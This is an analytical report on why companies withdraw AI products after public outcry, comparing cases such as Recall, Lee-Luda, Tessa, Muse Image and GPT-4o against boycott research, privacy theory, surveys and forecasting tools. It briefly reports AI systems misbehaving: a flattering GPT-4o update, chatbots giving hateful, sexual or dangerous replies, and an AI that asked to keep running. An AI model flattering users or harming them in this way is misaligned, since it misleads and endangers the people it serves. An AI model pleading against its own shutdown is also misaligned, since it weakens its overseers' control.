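Research on boycotts gives a better measure of how often protest fails, because sociologists can sample boycotts regardless of outcome. Brayden King of Northwestern University studied 133 boycotts of 177 companies that five national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. About 25 percent won a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports a rate of about 22 percent in a later sample of 210 boycotts of large companies. Both rates probably overstate how often protest in general succeeds, since a boycott that no journalist noticed is unlikely to be in either sample.

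King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy press coverage, especially if their reputations had recently declined. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explained that lost sales were seldom the reason, because many people who denounce a company keep buying from it and others were never its customers.

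King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found that share prices kept falling as press attention continued, by an average of about 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be $70 million a day. Few of the features that companies have withdrawn came close to earning that much. But the coverage may have caused only part of the fall, since investors may have been reacting to the same bad news as the reporters.

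Reputation had two separate effects. Boycotts of the most admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside *Fortune* magazine's rankings, while companies whose reputation had already declined conceded more readily in response to coverage. Unlike Clearview AI, Microsoft was an admired company, but its reputation had already declined by June 2024, when it postponed Recall while Congress was questioning it about security failures.

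King also found that established organisations attracted more coverage than informal groups. The ACLU's campaign against Amazon and the actors' union's campaign against Muse Image fit that pattern, but the outcries over Tessa and Google Earth each started with one person's screenshots. Most of the boycotts King studied predate social media, which lets individuals reach a large audience without a press office.

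In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) compared combinations of conditions in campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s. They found that wide-ranging protest helped activists when the company was highly visible and either the state supported the activists or the press was watching closely. Amazon was as visible in 2019 as in 2020, but it faced mass protests, constant coverage and a police reform bill in Congress at the same time only in 2020.

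### Information that leaves its setting

Press coverage explains why a company might listen, but not why people were angry. The most influential explanation of anger over privacy is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, acknowledges that the theory has become perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

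The theory starts from the fact that people share information in settings with their own rules. A patient may be happy for her doctor to send her records to another doctor but would object if he sold them to a marketing company, as Bit by Bit's *Privacy* puts it. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, breaks such a rule into three parts: the kind of information, the people involved (sender, recipient and subject), and the terms on which it passes between them, such as confidentiality or consent. A new technology that changes any of the three may provoke an outcry, even if the information was never secret.

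Nissenbaum gives the example of motorway tolls. A driver who paid cash was in plain view, but the collector didn't know her name and soon forgot the car. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a permanent database that many people can consult. Drivers were in public with both systems, so a simple division between public and private information can't explain why some of them minded the change.

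Lee-Luda more than once broke the rules under which couples had shared private messages. The messages went first to an app that measured affection, a use at least related to the relationship, and then to strangers. Muse Image used photographs that were already public, so Meta could say it had revealed nothing. But it changed the terms, because people who had made their pictures public had not agreed to let strangers remake them.

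One objection to Nissenbaum's theory is that it favours whatever people are used to. She partly accepts this. She treats a broken rule as a warning, then asks whether the new practice serves the setting's purpose better. For instance, secret ballots protect voters from pressure, but members of parliament vote openly so the public can hold them to account.

Contextual integrity explains objections much better than it explains withdrawals. Clearview AI put photographs that people had posted for friends into a police search engine, a more drastic change of setting than anything Muse Image did, yet Clearview kept its product. The theory also explains little about Galactica or Tessa, whose critics were not complaining about the movement of personal information.

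### Uses people reject even when the AI works

Some of Recall's critics objected to problems that could be fixed, while others objected to its purpose. The same distinction appears in research on public opinion. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a study of people's written reasons for accepting or rejecting uses of AI, separates cost-benefit reasoning from rule-based reasoning. A lower error rate can change only the cost-benefit reasoning.

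To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary how well the AI performs. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray did this in 2018 in experiments about machines that make moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war. People disliked machines making these decisions even when the decision turned out well. In 2025 Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of them with the AI of the time, and 58 percent if AI did the work better and more cheaply than people. They still opposed automating about 12 percent on moral grounds, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership.

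So better performance would win over much of the opposition, and the remaining objections are concentrated in a few roles. But these are stated opinions, and many people use chatbots for emotional support despite them.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, examined what lies behind such judgments. Each of 589 Americans considered 12 uses from a list of 100, ticked which of five qualities applied (risk, benefit to someone, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability), and then rated how acceptable the use was on a seven-point scale. Together, the five qualities predicted the average ratings very accurately.

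The experiment didn't vary performance, but making a product more accurate would mainly affect the first two qualities. Grammarly's Expert Review would still have been dishonest even if its advice had been excellent. The same people ticked the qualities and then gave the ratings, so some may have ticked "risky" because they already disapproved. To guard against this, the researchers also built measures that averaged the views of people who approved and people who disapproved.

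Participants found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable item. But they also accepted shutting down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to keep running, which suggests that the campaigners for GPT-4o were far from typical.

The role that a company gives its AI also affects acceptance. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 302 people considered an AI that either checked whether others had followed moral rules or made moral decisions itself. The average preference for AI was 47 for the checker and 34 for the decision-maker, a fairly small difference relative to the spread of opinions within each group (*d* is about 0.34). Participants who favoured the checker often mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives.

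### The cases compared

The table shows how the seven features from the start of this report apply to the withdrawals, the two restorations and six products that were not withdrawn. The default is the one for the people critics had in mind, and "no choice" means those people could not refuse. Time is counted from the day the public could have known about the product or the fault. The cost of reversal is a judgment of how much income, or how much of the rest of its business, the company risked by giving way. The table omits Sora's closure because it was probably a business decision.

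| Case | Who was affected | Default | Main objection | Cost of reversal | Reason given | Time to reversal | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee-Luda | Both | On | Hate speech, private chats | Low | Hateful remarks | 20 days | No, back after 21 months |
| Rite Aid's face matching | Subjects | No choice | Surveillance, false accusations | Low | Industry debate, doubtful usefulness | Under a month | Yes |
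| Police face matching (IBM, Amazon, Microsoft) | Subjects | No choice | Bias, surveillance | Low | Lack of rules, risk of abuse | About 2 years | Mostly |
| Facebook's face tagging | Users | On | Consent | Medium | Public concern, unclear rules | About 10 years | Partly |
| Ring's Flock integration | Subjects | No choice | Help to immigration enforcement | Low | Time and resources | 4 months | So far |
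| Recall | Both | On | Security, privacy | Medium | Feedback, security | 24 days | No, back after 10 months |
| Galactica | Users | Off | Invented references | Low | None in the notice | 2 days | Yes |
| Tessa | Users | Off | Dieting advice | Low | Possible harm | 1 day | Yes |
| Google Earth's image tool | The public | No choice | Realistic fakes | Low | Trust, broken policies | 1 day | So far |
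| Gemma in AI Studio | Subjects | No choice | False accusation | Low | Not a consumer tool | Days | Developers kept access |
| Expert Review | Subjects | No choice | Names used without consent | Low | Criticism | 7 days | So far |
| Muse Image tagging | Subjects | On | Faces used without consent | Low | Public feedback | 3 days | So far |
| Sora's open use of characters and the dead | Subjects | On | Copyright, consent | Medium | Owners' and families' wishes | 3 to 16 days | Until the app closed |
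| Character.AI's open chat for under-18s | Users | Off | Harm to children | Low | Regulators' questions, unknown effects | About a year | So far |
| Kumma bear | Users | Off | Sexual and dangerous talk | High | Safety audit | Days | No, back in about a week |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Users | Off | Dependence, access by minors | Low | Unknown long-term effects | 5 months | So far |
| Replika role-play (restored) | Users | No choice | Loss of a companion | Low | Users' loss | 7 weeks | For existing customers |
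| GPT-4o (restored) | Users | No choice | Loss of a companion or tool | Low | Users' complaints | Days | 6 months |
| ChatGPT | Users | Off | Invented facts | Low at launch | None | Stayed | |
| Clearview AI | Subjects | No choice | Surveillance, consent | High | None | Stayed | |
| AI Overviews | Users | On | Bad advice | High | None | Stayed | |
| Meta's training on posts | Subjects | On | Consent | High | None | Stayed | |
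| Friend | Both | No choice | Surveillance | High | None | Stayed | |
| Ring's Search Party | Both | On | Surveillance | High | None | Stayed | |

Only the amount a company stood to lose by reversing separates the withdrawn products from the survivors. Companies withdrew 12 of the 13 products with little to lose, all three with a moderate amount to lose, and one of the six with a lot to lose. That one was the Kumma bear, whose maker had little choice after OpenAI cut off its language model. ChatGPT was the only product with little to lose that survived.

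These ratings could be circular in the same way as the revenue explanation, but the pattern holds if a few disputed ratings are changed. If Character.AI's teenage users were rated as expensive to lose, for example, companies would still have withdrawn 11 of the 12 products that were cheap to withdraw and two of the seven that were expensive. These proportions don't show how likely the next product is to be withdrawn, because the six survivors are all well known.

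The other features do not distinguish the withdrawn products from the survivors. People had to opt out or had no choice in 11 of the 16 withdrawals and in five of the six survivors. Users and subjects also appear in both groups. Defaults have more to do with how a product comes back. Microsoft turned Recall off by default, and Superhuman promised to ask experts before using their names again.

### Speed and permanence

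Eight of the 16 withdrawals began within about a week. In all eight cases, critics could show the public a specific picture, video or piece of text, and in most of them anyone could repeat the test that produced it. ChatGPT and AI Overviews were just as easy to test but were not withdrawn, so easily demonstrated problems were associated more with a fast response, which may be a repair, than with withdrawal.

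In Johnson and colleagues' cases, consumer products were withdrawn sooner than systems used on people who didn't know about them, and much of that difference may be the time it took those people to find out. Rite Aid had scanned shoppers for nearly eight years when Reuters exposed the programme, and it switched the system off the same month. Expert Review ran for seven months before the press noticed it, and was withdrawn a week later. The clearest counterexample is Amazon, which kept selling face matching to police for two years after the ACLU disclosed the sales.

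The seriousness of the harm doesn't predict how quickly a company acts. Families alleged that Character.AI had contributed to children's deaths, and the company took about a year to end open-ended chat for minors. Meta removed Muse Image's tagging in three days over pictures that were mostly silly. A company facing a wrongful-death claim has a legal reason to dispute the harm, but Meta could not dispute that a stranger's face was in the picture.

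Withdrawals were least likely to last when the company had few other products and the complaint had a technical fix. Scatter Lab and FoloToy both brought their products back with new safeguards. Microsoft had many other products, but it also brought back Recall, having built a line of computers around features like it. Nobody has found a technical fix for using people's faces without asking them. Five of the withdrawals that have lasted so far date from 2026 and are less than ten months old, so they could still be reversed, as Scatter Lab's Lee-Luda was after 21 months.

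Conceding to critics doesn't necessarily end a dispute. In the American anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s and 1980s, companies that met a demand often attracted more protest, while those that refused tended to push activists towards related issues, according to Rice Business. Similarly, Senator Markey kept pressing Ring about face recognition after it dropped Flock. Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. After years of denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories, Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and then set up a permanent committee on the subject, according to Kellogg Insight.

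### Where the studies disagree

King found that press coverage was the best predictor of a concession, while Pi and colleagues found that well-publicised campaigns failed when the demand was too costly. The difference probably lies in what the activists asked for. Many boycotts seek something modest. In 2001, a civil rights group boycotted Toyota over an advertisement, and the company pulled it soon afterwards. But critics of Project Nimbus wanted Google to abandon a government contract. Coverage makes refusing more damaging to a company, which is enough to win a concession when the demand is easy to meet.

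Pi and colleagues found that affected people were more likely to get a remedy when they could trace the harm to a particular organisation. But in Richards and colleagues' data, incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or operator made up 9.4 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with a tagged response. Most of the incidents without a known culprit involved deepfakes, and the responses came from parents, schools and legislators who were angry that they had nobody to hold responsible. The two findings are compatible because people can seek a remedy from a known culprit, and they demand new laws when they can't identify who is responsible.

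The two studies also differ on why systems were abandoned. Owners who gave reasons in Johnson and colleagues' cases often cited harm, whereas doubts about effectiveness top Redden and colleagues' list. This is partly because Johnson's team defined abandonment as a decision to drop a system over its actual or potential harm. But governments may also find it easier to admit that a system didn't work than that it treated people unfairly. Rite Aid was the only company in the table to mention doubtful usefulness, and it did so while facing an accusation of racial bias.

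## Whether companies can foresee a reversal

The features associated with past withdrawals show how easily a company could give up a product, not whether people will object to it. For a warning to help, the company has to receive it in time, it has to reach the people who decide, and acting on it has to be the right choice. Any of these conditions can fail. NEDA had a complaint about Tessa's food advice months before it took the bot down, but still planned to rely on Tessa more. Microsoft was unlikely to hear a warning about Recall because it had shown the feature to hardly anyone outside the company. OpenAI could have predicted complaints about ChatGPT's invented references, but cancelling the launch over them would have deprived hundreds of millions of people of a product they came to use every week.

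### Social media monitoring

Dai and colleagues built the most carefully worked-out warning system, PuLSE, and ran it on 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, dating from December 2022 to November 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Software turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns 64 recurring topics from the first 16 weeks of posts and describes each post by the few topics that fit it best. A language model then reads sample posts and names the topics.
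2. Every day, the program checks how well these topics describe the new posts. If the fit becomes clearly worse, it learns a new set of topics. This happened only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.
3. A person chooses which topics to watch, for example people relying on ChatGPT as a therapist.
4. The program raises an alert when the evidence is strong that a watched topic has grown by more than 5 percent over its earlier average.

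The last step needs a statistical test designed for daily checking, because an ordinary test checked every day will sooner or later give a false alarm by chance. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets each day that the topic has grown. If it hasn't, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10. The program therefore raises the alert at $10, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 10 percent however long it runs. If it watches ten topics at once, each has to reach $100 to keep the same overall limit.

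When Dai and colleagues started the test at GPT-4o's release in May 2024, the topic of emotional reliance on ChatGPT set off an alert on 20 October 2024. The alert came on 13 November when they monitored ten topics, and on 16 December when they monitored 64. All three dates are months before April 2025, when a flattering update made GPT-4o's personality a public issue. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 percent of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 3 percent in November 2025.

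The researchers chose the topic already knowing the outcome. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and they concede that it isn't obvious anyone would have considered it important. When they used the topics the program had learned in early 2023, the therapy topic never set off an alert, because the program's version of it was too vague. A company running PuLSE in 2024 would have had to guess which of dozens of topics mattered.

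PuLSE also detected growing use rather than growing anger. Most people who post that ChatGPT helped them through a bad month are pleased with it. But 6.6 percent of posts about companionship complained of a recent drop in quality, against 1 percent of those about therapy and 3 percent of all posts, which pointed towards a protest. People who treated ChatGPT as a companion were apparently the most sensitive to updates. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum involved emotional attachment or support, although OpenAI's economists put such conversations at under 2 percent of ChatGPT messages. Usage figures alone would have made this group look unimportant. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so the forum is a poor guide to how many people felt the same way.

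OpenAI probably knew without PuLSE that people were becoming attached to its models. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o discussed emotional reliance, and in March 2025 it published a four-week experiment on the subject. After the GPT-5 protest, Sam Altman wrote that the company had been "closely tracking" such use for about a year. It had still removed GPT-4o without notice, and seems to have misjudged how people would react. Monitoring posts about therapy could not have measured that reaction. Dai and colleagues do not say what OpenAI should have done with the information.

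### Audience tests

Google tested public reaction to an advertisement before airing it, but the test failed to predict the backlash. During the 2024 Olympics, the company ran "Dear Sydney", in which a father uses the Gemini chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Viewers complained that a child should write such a letter herself. Google dropped "Dear Sydney" from its Olympics rotation after a week, saying the advertisement had "tested well before airing", as Webster (2024) reported in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*.

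Google did not publish its test, but System1, a company that measures viewers' emotional responses to advertisements, independently gave the advertisement 4.4 out of 5.9. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, System1 gave Ring's lost-dog advertisement 4.5, the third-highest score among the advertisements released early, which averaged 3.2 (*Early Testing Shows 2026 Could Be the Strongest Big Game Ad Year*, 2026). Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements of 2024 and 2025, made with generative AI, each scored 5.9 and drew heavy criticism.

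| Advertisement | System1 score, out of 5.9 | Main complaint | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, "Dear Sydney", 2024 | 4.4 | AI takes over a child's personal letter | Dropped it after a week |
| Coca-Cola, Christmas 2024 | 5.9 | Soulless, and made with AI | Made another with AI the next year |
| Ring, "Search Party", 2026 | 4.5 | The cameras could search for people | Kept the feature, dropped Flock |

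These are advertisements, not products, and they are famous because people complained about them. Still, all three scored far above the 2.3 average for American advertisements, so a high score did not prevent a backlash. The one that its owner pulled scored about the same as Ring's.

One reason is that these tests report an average. Suppose a company shows an advertisement to 150 people. If 147 give it 4.6 and three find it repellent and give it 1, the average is still about 4.5. But three in 150 is 2 percent, and 2 percent of 30 million viewers is 600,000 people, enough to fill social media with complaints. Jeff Sherman, who runs a marketing agency, told MediaPost (*What Marketers Can Learn From Backlash To Coke AI Ads*, 2025) that platforms' algorithms can amplify a small, vocal minority. He was talking about Coca-Cola, but the point applies at least as well to Google.

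Test audiences also see the advertisement without the facts that critics later attach to it. System1's respondents in 2024 did not know that Coca-Cola had used AI, according to MediaPost. In Ring's case, the missing fact was the Flock partnership. PeakMetrics' *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* sorted posts on X by subject. Posts about the advertisement itself were 35 percent positive and 24 percent negative, while those about Flock were 4 percent positive and 61 percent negative. PeakMetrics sells this kind of monitoring, and a post that attacked the advertisement by mentioning Flock could have fallen into either group. But the pattern suggests that the test was roughly right about the advertisement and did not cover what viewers would learn afterwards.

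Opinions can also change after the broadcast. When System1 later rated "Dear Sydney" again, its score had fallen to 3.7. Vanessa Chin, a System1 executive, took this as a sign that the novelty of AI wears off quickly, though she acknowledged that press coverage influences how people see an advertisement. A better test might show the panel a hostile headline along with the product and count the people who are furious, instead of averaging everyone's ratings.

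Social media reaction is a poor measure to test predictions against. The University of Florida's *7th Annual Brand Bowl Brings Gen Z Insights to Super Bowl Ads* compared focus groups with social media in 2025 and found that they often disagreed. A Pfizer advertisement about cancer scored 8.74 out of 10 with the focus group but drew many hostile posts, mostly from opponents of the company's vaccines. Many seemingly negative posts about an NFL advertisement were jokes using its catchphrase.

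### Surveys and public deliberation

Eriksson and colleagues had participants judge 100 uses of AI and offered the results as a tool for anticipating public resistance. They tested their formula by leaving out each use in turn, fitting the formula to the other 99 and predicting the missing rating. The predictions were very accurate. But the formula requires data on how many people consider the new use risky, dishonest or unnatural, so a company would have to run a survey, which could simply ask whether people found the product acceptable. The formula is more useful for finding out what to change, such as the dishonesty of Grammarly's borrowed names.

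The study predicted survey opinions, but companies often keep products that surveys show to be unpopular. In noyb's survey, few of Meta's German users wanted the company to train AI on their data, and Meta did it anyway. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI accepted it more. If experience causes acceptance, a survey before launch will overstate lasting resistance. Acceptance may also lead to experience, since people who dislike AI avoid it.

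A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they knew more. A roughly representative group reads briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and answers the same questions before and afterwards. Meta ran one on chatbots with Stanford University in 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that drew on past conversations or seemed human, as long as people knew about it. The forum did not discuss image generators, but Meta ignored the participants' condition three years later, when it let strangers use people's Instagram photos in Muse Image without telling the people whose photos they were.

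A deliberative poll predicts public outrage poorly because its participants read briefing papers before giving their views, while the people who are outraged on launch day have read only a headline. It is better suited to deciding whether the company should launch the product. No published study has compared the results of surveys or deliberation with a set of later withdrawals.

### Simulated respondents

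Several start-ups sell a cheaper substitute for surveys, in which a language model answers as if it were a particular kind of person. The most detailed version is a "digital twin", a model that is given one real person's answers to hundreds of questions and then answers new ones as that person.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions and on those people's digital twins. They compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms. The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, where 1 would mean a perfect match in who scored higher or lower and 0 would mean no relationship. On a separate measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, models given only basic facts such as age and education scored 0.746, and random guesses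 scored 0.629.

A company mostly wants to know what people think on average, and the twins' estimates of that average were off by about a third of a standard deviation. According to Peng and colleagues, asking ten real people would give about the same error. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same bias. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, which is a serious fault in predicting a backlash, since a backlash starts with the people whose views are most extreme.

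Language models predict people's general attitudes to AI better than their views on specific uses. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey and had them answer its questions about AI. Several models reproduced much of the ranking of age and education groups on broad attitudes. They had particular trouble with attitudes to concrete uses of AI at work, the questions closest to what a company would ask before a launch.

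Other researchers have simulated online arguments, with many copies of a model posting and replying to one another. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), the simulated users drifted towards neutral positions, and the paper calls such simulations "far from being suited" to quantitative prediction. A likely reason, given in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), is that developers train their models to be polite and agreeable. *LLMs are Introvert* (2025) compared simulated users with real ones in three online events. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated users scored 0.63 for stance (for, against or neutral) and 0.61 for emotions.

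None of these studies compared simulated reactions to a product with what its maker later did. Researchers would have to make that comparison using launches that happened after the model's training data ends, because a model trained on coverage of the Muse Image affair could recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Newer models may do better than those in the 2025 papers.

### Tools that list possible harms

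Another group of tools helps designers imagine what could go wrong. AHA! takes a description of an AI system and uses a language model to write examples of how its failures could hurt different groups of people. Farsight finds news reports of past incidents relevant to what a developer is building, then suggests possible uses, affected people and harms.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products, and compares them on features such as the intended users and the type of output. A language model preferred its recommendations to those of a simpler system in 86.2 percent of comparisons. Another language model, GPT-4o, had supplied the relevance scores from which RiskLens learned its ranking, so the result partly measures whether one model agrees with another, though people checked a sample.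 On products from the following twenty months, RiskLens won 85.3 percent of comparisons. Both tests measured whether the incidents seemed relevant, not whether similar incidents later happened.

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 24 people who build AI products write privacy assessments with a tool that came in two versions, and 13 privacy experts rated the results. Both versions produced good assessments, but the one with a language model did better than the one that was only a document template. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people. AI suggestions improved the assessments of a companion chatbot but made little difference for software that allocates donated kidneys, where the teams needed more specialised knowledge.

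Neither study checked the lists against later events. A list of plausible harms is useful to a design team, but nearly every AI product has plausible harms, including products that nobody complained about. Govers and colleagues also describe a card game called Judgment Call, which comes closer to anticipating a backlash. Designers write imaginary reviews of their product, including one-star reviews from unhappy users. The game covers only users, so it could miss objections from other people, such as a passer-by filmed by a doorbell camera.

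### What a good forecast would be worth

Even a checklist that predicted reversals fairly well would raise many false alarms, because reversals are rare. Suppose companies reverse 2 percent of launches, and the checklist catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 launches, it would flag 16 of the 20 that end in a reversal and 98 of the 980 that don't. Only 16 of the 114 flagged launches, about 14 percent, would be reversed.

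| Share of launches reversed | Reversals caught | Other launches wrongly flagged | Flags per 1,000 launches | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 114 | 14% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 108 | 9% |
| 2% | 80% | 2% | 36 | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% |

All these figures are invented, since nobody has counted launches and reversals across the industry. The table suggests that a company gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more reversals. The company could also use the checklist only for risky products, such as those that use strangers' faces, where reversals are presumably more common.

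A flag that is right 14 percent of the time is still useful if the response costs little. In the first row, the company takes 114 precautions to prevent at most 16 reversals, or about seven precautions per reversal. Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a reversal costs more than about seven times as much as a precaution. Changing a default before launch might easily meet that condition, but cancelling the product would not, because the company would cancel about six good products for every bad one.

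### Release policies and advisory boards

The leading laboratories have detailed policies on when a model is too dangerous to release, but these concern catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The original version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also deals with catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but only for models that could cause severe harm by changing people's beliefs on a large scale.

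None of these policies makes public acceptance a condition of release, and Google Earth's image tool or Muse Image's tagging would have passed all of them. This omission is defensible because a company can withdraw an unpopular feature but can't undo an epidemic. OpenAI comes closest with "iterative deployment", its principle of releasing systems in steps, partly to give society time to adapt. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard requires teams to identify the people a system affects as part of an impact assessment, but Recall still drew a backlash two years later.

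Advisory boards have a mixed record. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn decisions about individual posts but cannot stop a product launch.

The best evidence that a board can foresee a reversal comes from Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition in police body cameras, and the company agreed. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the drones anyway. Within days he paused the project, and nine board members resigned.

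| Case | Warning | Did the people deciding have it? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Complaint about its food advice | Yes | Planned to rely on it more, then shut it down |
| Axon's Taser drones | Ethics board's vote | Yes | Announced them, then paused |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Research on emotional reliance | Yes, according to Altman | Removed it without notice, then restored it |
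| Muse Image tagging | Actors' objections to Sora's opt-out rules | The objections were public, but Meta's discussions are not | Launched, then removed it |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Advisers' objections | Yes | Postponed, then shelved it |

In most of these cases, those who had the warning gave it too little weight, as OpenAI did when testers felt that a GPT-4o update was slightly off. But the table overrepresents failures, because a company that heeds a warning usually drops the idea without anyone outside hearing about it. Adult mode is in the table only because OpenAI had already announced it.

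### Precautions that work without a forecast

A company that can't tell which launches will go wrong can make all of them easier to correct. The simplest way is to leave a feature off until users turn it on. Microsoft did this with Recall after the outcry and could easily have done it at the start. However, opt-in protects a feature's users better than it protects the people the feature records, and it would have badly weakened Ring's Search Party.

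A company that first releases a product to a small group finds common faults but misses rare ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 triggers a particular offensive reply. In a trial with 2,000 users, like the one Scatter Lab ran before it launched Lee-Luda, the reply has about an 18 percent chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Among the 820,000 people who used the public version, about 82 would get it. So a company should widen the release in steps, and look at what people complain about as well as how much they use the product.

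There is a little evidence that gradual releases are better received. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a favourable reaction on Reddit to Anthropic's Claude 4, whose release coincided with the public launch of Claude Code, a programming tool that had previously had a waiting list. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gained many users suddenly in early 2025, and complaints about overloaded servers dominated much of its early reception. Rahimzadeh and colleagues credit Claude's success mainly to how well the model suited programmers' work, so the waiting list may have contributed little.

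Notice matters most when the company is taking something away. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people mourned their old companion less when they could go back to it, which suggests that a company should keep the old version available alongside the new one for a while. OpenAI did not do this in August 2025, and the head of ChatGPT later called that a mistake. Notice also helps subjects, who can't object to a product they don't know about. If Meta had notified people whenever a stranger used their photos, they could at least have refused before the next picture.

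A company with a removal plan has decided in advance who can switch the product off, what happens to the data and what users will do without it. NEDA had no such plan, so its callers lost both the helpline and the chatbot. Keeping the helpline open for a few more months would have cost money, but NEDA could then have closed Tessa without leaving callers with nowhere to turn. Character.AI did better when it cut teenagers' chat time over four weeks instead of overnight, though nobody has measured whether that made the loss easier.

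### Concealment and unpopular products

One objection is that a company that learns to predict outrage may use the skill to avoid being caught. Rite Aid's alleged order to staff to keep quiet about its face scanning and Meta's memo about launching face recognition while critics were busy fit that pattern. The Coca-Cola tests create a milder temptation. Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* observed that hiding the role of AI could make advertisements more effective, but urged companies not to hide it.

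The evidence that secrecy makes the eventual scandal worse is fairly weak. Rite Aid's secrecy worked for nearly eight years, and although the FTC later held it against the company, an executive in 2012 might have thought the risk worth taking. A better protection against secrecy is to have outsiders make the forecast. Dai and colleagues work at a university and publish their results on a website that updates daily, so OpenAI can't suppress an alert. They also suggest building platforms where the public can report problems with AI products directly. This kind of monitoring relies on what people post, so it would not have exposed Rite Aid's cameras, whose subjects didn't know about them. For hidden products, the only real safeguard is a duty to tell people, which companies rarely accept unless a law imposes it.

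Another objection is that companies would drop useful products that many people dislike at first. A checklist based on the failure of Galactica would probably have flagged ChatGPT, which was released two weeks later. Pfizer would have been wrong to withdraw its cancer advertisement because opponents of vaccines attacked it. The people who benefit from a product may also be few or quiet, like the isolated users who found GPT-4o helpful, while its critics are organised.

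Early hostility can also fade. In 2023, the topics PuLSE identified on r/ChatGPT included one about controversies and bans. By April 2024 that topic had disappeared, as people came to treat ChatGPT as an ordinary product. A company that had withdrawn at the peak of those arguments would have misread them. But people can also stop complaining because they have given up, and forum posts don't show which happened.

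The best answer to this objection is to use a forecast to decide how to launch a product, and to judge the harm when deciding whether to launch it. Expected anger is a good reason to ask permission, start small and explain what the product does, but it is a good reason to cancel only if the people likely to be angry are right. Muse Image's critics had a sound complaint, because Meta was using their faces without asking. A company that considers only how many people will complain, and how strongly, can't distinguish those critics from the people who attacked Pfizer.
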